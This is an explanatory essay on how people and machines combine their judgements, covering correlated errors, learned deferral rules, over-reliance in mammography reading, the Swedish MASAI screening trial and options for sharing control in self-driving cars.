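If a person and a model are each right on 90 per cent of scenes and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. With κ = 0.22, near the middle of the range that Li and colleagues measured between people and models, this rises to 0.82 + 0.22 × 0.18, or about 86 per cent. On the other 14 per cent, exactly one of them is wrong. Because they are equally accurate, each is wrong alone on 7 per cent of scenes. Each is wrong on 10 per cent in total, so both are wrong on the remaining 3 per cent.

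For any two observers with the same error rate q, the share is

both wrong = q² + κ·q·(1 − q)

| κ, when each is 90% accurate | They agree | Exactly one is right | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 18% | 1% |
| 0.22 | 86% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.39 (typical of two people on distorted photographs) | 89% | 11% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 10% |

A machine would therefore make a somewhat better partner for a person than a second, equally accurate person would. But when errors are rare, correlation between the partners' errors accounts for nearly all joint failures, because q² becomes negligible next to κ·q. Two observers who each fail once in 1,000 scenes would fail together about once in 4,500 at κ = 0.22, compared with once in a million if their errors were unrelated.

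A single κ also doesn't show where joint failures happen. Suppose that one scene in ten is foggy, and that the person and the machine each misread 5 per cent of clear scenes and 55 per cent of foggy ones. Each is wrong on 10 per cent overall. Even if their errors are unrelated within each kind of weather, both fail on 3.25 per cent of all scenes, and κ is 0.25. More than nine in ten of those joint failures are in fog, where both fail on 30 per cent of scenes. Xu and colleagues found that a κ measured on mild distortions may not hold for severe ones.

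### Knowing whom to believe

At κ = 0.22, the pair could be right on 97 per cent of scenes, but only if someone picks the right answer every time the person and the machine disagree. If t is the share of those disagreements that end with the right answer, the pair's accuracy is 83 + 14t per cent. Tossing a coin, always believing the machine and always believing the person each make t one half, which gives 90 per cent, the same as either alone. To do better, the pair needs some clue about which of them is right on a given scene.

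Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, used confidence to help decide how much weight to give a person's answer and a machine's. They had 145 people sort noisy photographs into 16 categories and rate their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same images. A statistical model learned from images with known labels how far to trust each level of confidence and which mistakes people and networks typically made. It used this to combine one person's answer with one network's.

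The table shows how often the combined answer was right, averaged over the five networks.

| Noise | Using the two answers alone | Adding confidence and typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 89.5% | 93.3% |
| Low | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| High | 76.9% | 85.0% |
| Highest | 63.6% | 74.8% |

The clues mattered most on the hardest images. The networks' confidence contributed more than people's, perhaps because each network scored all 16 labels while each person gave one rating.

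Steyvers and colleagues also worked out when a person and a network should beat both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Let d_H and d_M be how clearly the person's and the network's internal scores separate the right label from the wrong ones, relative to the noise in those scores. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of scores. (This correlation is not κ, which compares only right and wrong answers.) If the scores are equally noisy, a pair's accuracy rises with r, where

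for a person and a network, r² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ·d_H·d_M)/(1 − ρ²)

for two people, r² = 2·d_H²/(1 + ρ)

and two networks follow the same rule as two people. In the experiment ρ was about 0.4 between a person and a network and about 0.7 between two people. If everyone has d = 1, r² is 1.43 for the mixed pair and 1.18 for the two people, so the machine is the more useful partner.

That advantage disappears if one partner is much weaker. With the correlations Steyvers and colleagues use in their predictions, adding a person to a network helps more than adding a second network only if d_H is at least about 72 per cent of d_M. AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes helped a person less than another person did. The networks were old designs, and some newer models may be too far ahead for people to help them.

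The method also needs images with known answers to learn how reliable each party's confidence is. No such images exist for a scene that nobody has seen before, and a network can be just as confident about a bear as about a dog.

### When a person has the last word

In that study a formula made the final choice. More often a person sees the machine's answer and then decides, and the results are worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together.

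On average, the combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The averages hide large differences:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better member alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 |
| People better than the machine | +0.46 |
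| Machine better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks could be chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Driving in a novel scene is mostly a matter of deciding between options, such as stopping or going round, so it belongs with the tasks where a person and a machine together did worse than the better of the two alone.

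In one set of experiments, people and machines together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but not when the machine was. People sorting photographs of birds were right 81 per cent of the time and the machine 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the machine 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the machine is wrong. If so, a driver is most useful in scenes she understands better than the car does.

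Comparing the team with its better member is a demanding test, because a designer often doesn't know in advance which member will be better. But without that comparison, a study can make a person's contribution look larger than it is. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can beat their own unaided scores just by always following a more accurate machine, in which case there is no obvious reason to involve them.

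### Relying too much and too little

A person who makes the final decision can follow the machine when it is wrong (over-reliance) or overrule or ignore it when it is right (under-reliance). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of both errors among doctors. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) alongside suggestions that they believed came from new software. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The experimenters made the suggestions wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than real screening software would be, so the study shows that even experts can over-rely on a machine, but not how often they do so in a clinic.

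People can also be misled when the software gives no prompt. Ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without software prompts. Of the cancers that the software missed, they found 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. With prompts, the readers and the software therefore both missed 61 per cent of those cancers, instead of 29 per cent. Testing people and machines separately thus gives an unreliable estimate of how often both will fail, because a person who has seen the machine's answer no longer errs independently of it. A driver whose car keeps its speed as it approaches a broken-down lorry has, in effect, seen the car's answer that nothing is there.

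The evidence for under-reliance is less direct. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases and those who couldn't scored 74, while the model alone scored 92. Some doctors may have dismissed its correct suggestions, but the trial didn't measure why they gained so little.

Telling people why the machine gave an answer doesn't reliably help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from explanations or from displaying the machine's confidence. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same literature and offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with gains in studies where people learned afterwards whether the answer was right, and with losses in studies where they didn't. The studies also differed in other ways, so feedback may not explain the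 difference. Drivers get little such feedback, because a driver who overrides her car seldom finds out what it would have done.

### Rules that learn when to defer

If people are poor at deciding when to trust a machine, engineers can give that decision to a rule. A basic rule passes a case to a person whenever the machine's confidence is low, but this ignores whether the person would do any better. A learned deferral rule estimates both. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes the standard approach, in which engineers train the rule on a set of cases with the correct answers and the person's own answers, and count both mistakes and the cost of asking. For a case x, the machine should defer when

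P(person wrong | x) + cost of asking < P(machine wrong | x)

Suppose asking a remote assistant for help counts as 0.05 of a mistake. At a red light with a police officer in the junction, the machine might have a 40 per cent chance of being wrong and the assistant 10 per cent, so the car should ask. In dense fog, the machine might also have a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, but the assistant, looking through the same cameras, might have a 45 per cent chance. Asking would make things worse, so the car should slow down instead. A rule based only on the machine's confidence would treat the two scenes alike.

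A learned rule can also choose which people to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) reports a test on noisy photographs with three groups of human labellers. The comparison rule kept the machine's answer if the machine was at least 50 per cent confident and otherwise picked a group at random. The learned rule sent images to groups that were more likely to get them right.

Deferral still wastes information because the final answer comes from only one party. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example with four possible answers, in which the machine sees one yes-or-no fact and the person sees another. If each fact rules out half the answers, each party alone is right half the time, and so is any rule that picks between them. Combining the two facts gives the right answer every time. Waymo's remote assistance partly combines information in this way, since the car checks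 an assistant's path against its own sensor data.

A learned deferral rule can only estimate whether the person or the machine will be right from similar earlier cases, so novel scenes are hard for it for the same reason they are hard for vision models. Its estimate of the person's accuracy can also go out of date. For example, a remote assistant at the end of a night shift may be less accurate than the rested one whose answers trained the rule. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem.

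### Breast-cancer screening

The best evidence that dividing work between people and machines can succeed comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, MASAI randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with software. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software group worked.

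1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9. Two read those scoring 10, about 7 per cent of the total.
3. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but they were to turn on the software's marks around suspicious spots only after completing their own reading.
4. They then cleared the woman or recalled her for tests. They could also send a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

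The software set how much human attention each examination got, but it never cleared anyone by itself. The figures on cancers that appeared later come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
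| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found later, between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers per woman screened with 44 per cent fewer readings, and recalled hardly any more healthy women. Extra detections do little good if all of them are tumours that would never have caused trouble, so the cancers that appear between screenings are an important check. Those cancers fell by 12 per cent, which could be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The interval excludes a 20 per cent increase, the limit the researchers had set in advance. None of the trial's analyses measured deaths.

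Part of the success probably comes from telling radiologists which women are more likely to have cancer. People miss rare targets more often, as they did with hazards in dashboard clips. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more willing to recall women in the high-risk group and less willing to recall those in the low-risk group. Radiologists still used their own judgement. They were told to recall the roughly 1 per cent of women with the highest risk scores unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 39 per cent of them.

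The software also detects some cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that it gave its highest score, 10, to about 45 per cent of cancers that surfaced between screenings, far more than the roughly 10 per cent expected by chance. But no reader can catch every cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look back at the mammograms of 119 women with such cancers, and in 82 the radiologists still saw no sign of cancer.

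In MASAI, one or two radiologists with software did better than two without it. No group had software alone, so the trial doesn't show that a person and software together beat software alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the software's result. Any examination the software scored high enough went to a joint meeting, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. This keeps the human and machine errors independent, but doesn't reduce the amount of reading the radiologists do.

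### What does not carry over to driving

A mammogram doesn't change while people think about it. In MASAI, nearly 4 per cent of examinations went to a joint meeting, and a radiologist could finish her own reading before turning on the software's marks. A driver has only seconds to judge a changing scene and no second reader to consult. Often the car is already acting on its own interpretation, so she can't form her own view first.

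Mistakes in screening and driving also do different amounts of harm. If radiologists recall a healthy woman, she has an anxious wait and more tests before her doctors correct the mistake. A car that brakes needlessly on a motorway may cause a crash. The trial also hardly tested performance on novel images, because every image came from one make of machine and the software's maker had calibrated the risk scores beforehand.

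A stopped car with a remote assistant comes closest to screening, since the decision can wait in both cases. In the Austin school-bus case, one wrong "No" was enough to send the car past children. A company could use double reading for such questions and let the car go only if two assistants independently answer "No". The second answer would add little delay if both assistants worked at the same time.

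### Veto, averaging, deferral or advice

Designers have four main ways to settle a disagreement between a person and a machine.

| Division of work | Pattern of errors it suits | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: either party can stop the action | Each misses different dangers and rarely raises false alarms | Under a second if the machine holds the veto |
| Averaging: the action is a mixture of both answers | Both make small errors in different directions | Almost none, but both must already be acting |
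| Deferral: a rule gives the decision to one party | Each is weak on kinds of scene that the rule can recognise | Long enough for that party to understand the scene |
| Advice: the machine suggests and the person decides | The person can tell good suggestions from bad | Long enough to check the suggestion |

With a veto, either the person or the machine can force a stop, so there is no need to decide which of them is right. If each misses 10 per cent of dangers and κ is 0.22, together they miss 3 per cent. But a veto also increases false alarms. If each stops needlessly in 1 per cent of safe scenes, the pair does so in up to 2 per cent. Automatic emergency braking keeps false alarms rare by waiting until a crash is almost certain. A person's veto over the machine is less dependable, because it works only while the person is watching.

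Averaging the driver's and the machine's steering works well for keeping to the middle of a lane. If their errors have the same typical size and a correlation of 0.4, the error of the average is typically about 16 per cent smaller. Averaging is dangerous when they choose different ways round an obstacle. If a driver swerves left round a sofa and the machine swerves right with equal force, the car goes straight into it. A shared wheel also lets a driver weaken a correct manoeuvre, as in de Winter's estimate of collisions.

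Deferring to a remote assistant is the natural choice when a police officer is directing traffic at a red light, provided the car can recognize that people read this kind of scene better. The assistant has time to watch the officer's gesture because the car is already stopped. Advice depends even more on having enough time, because people in a hurry tend to accept or ignore a suggestion without checking it. It suits a radiologist at a screen, or a remote assistant approving a path for a parked car. A driver with two seconds to react gets more from automatic braking than from advice about what may be in the road.
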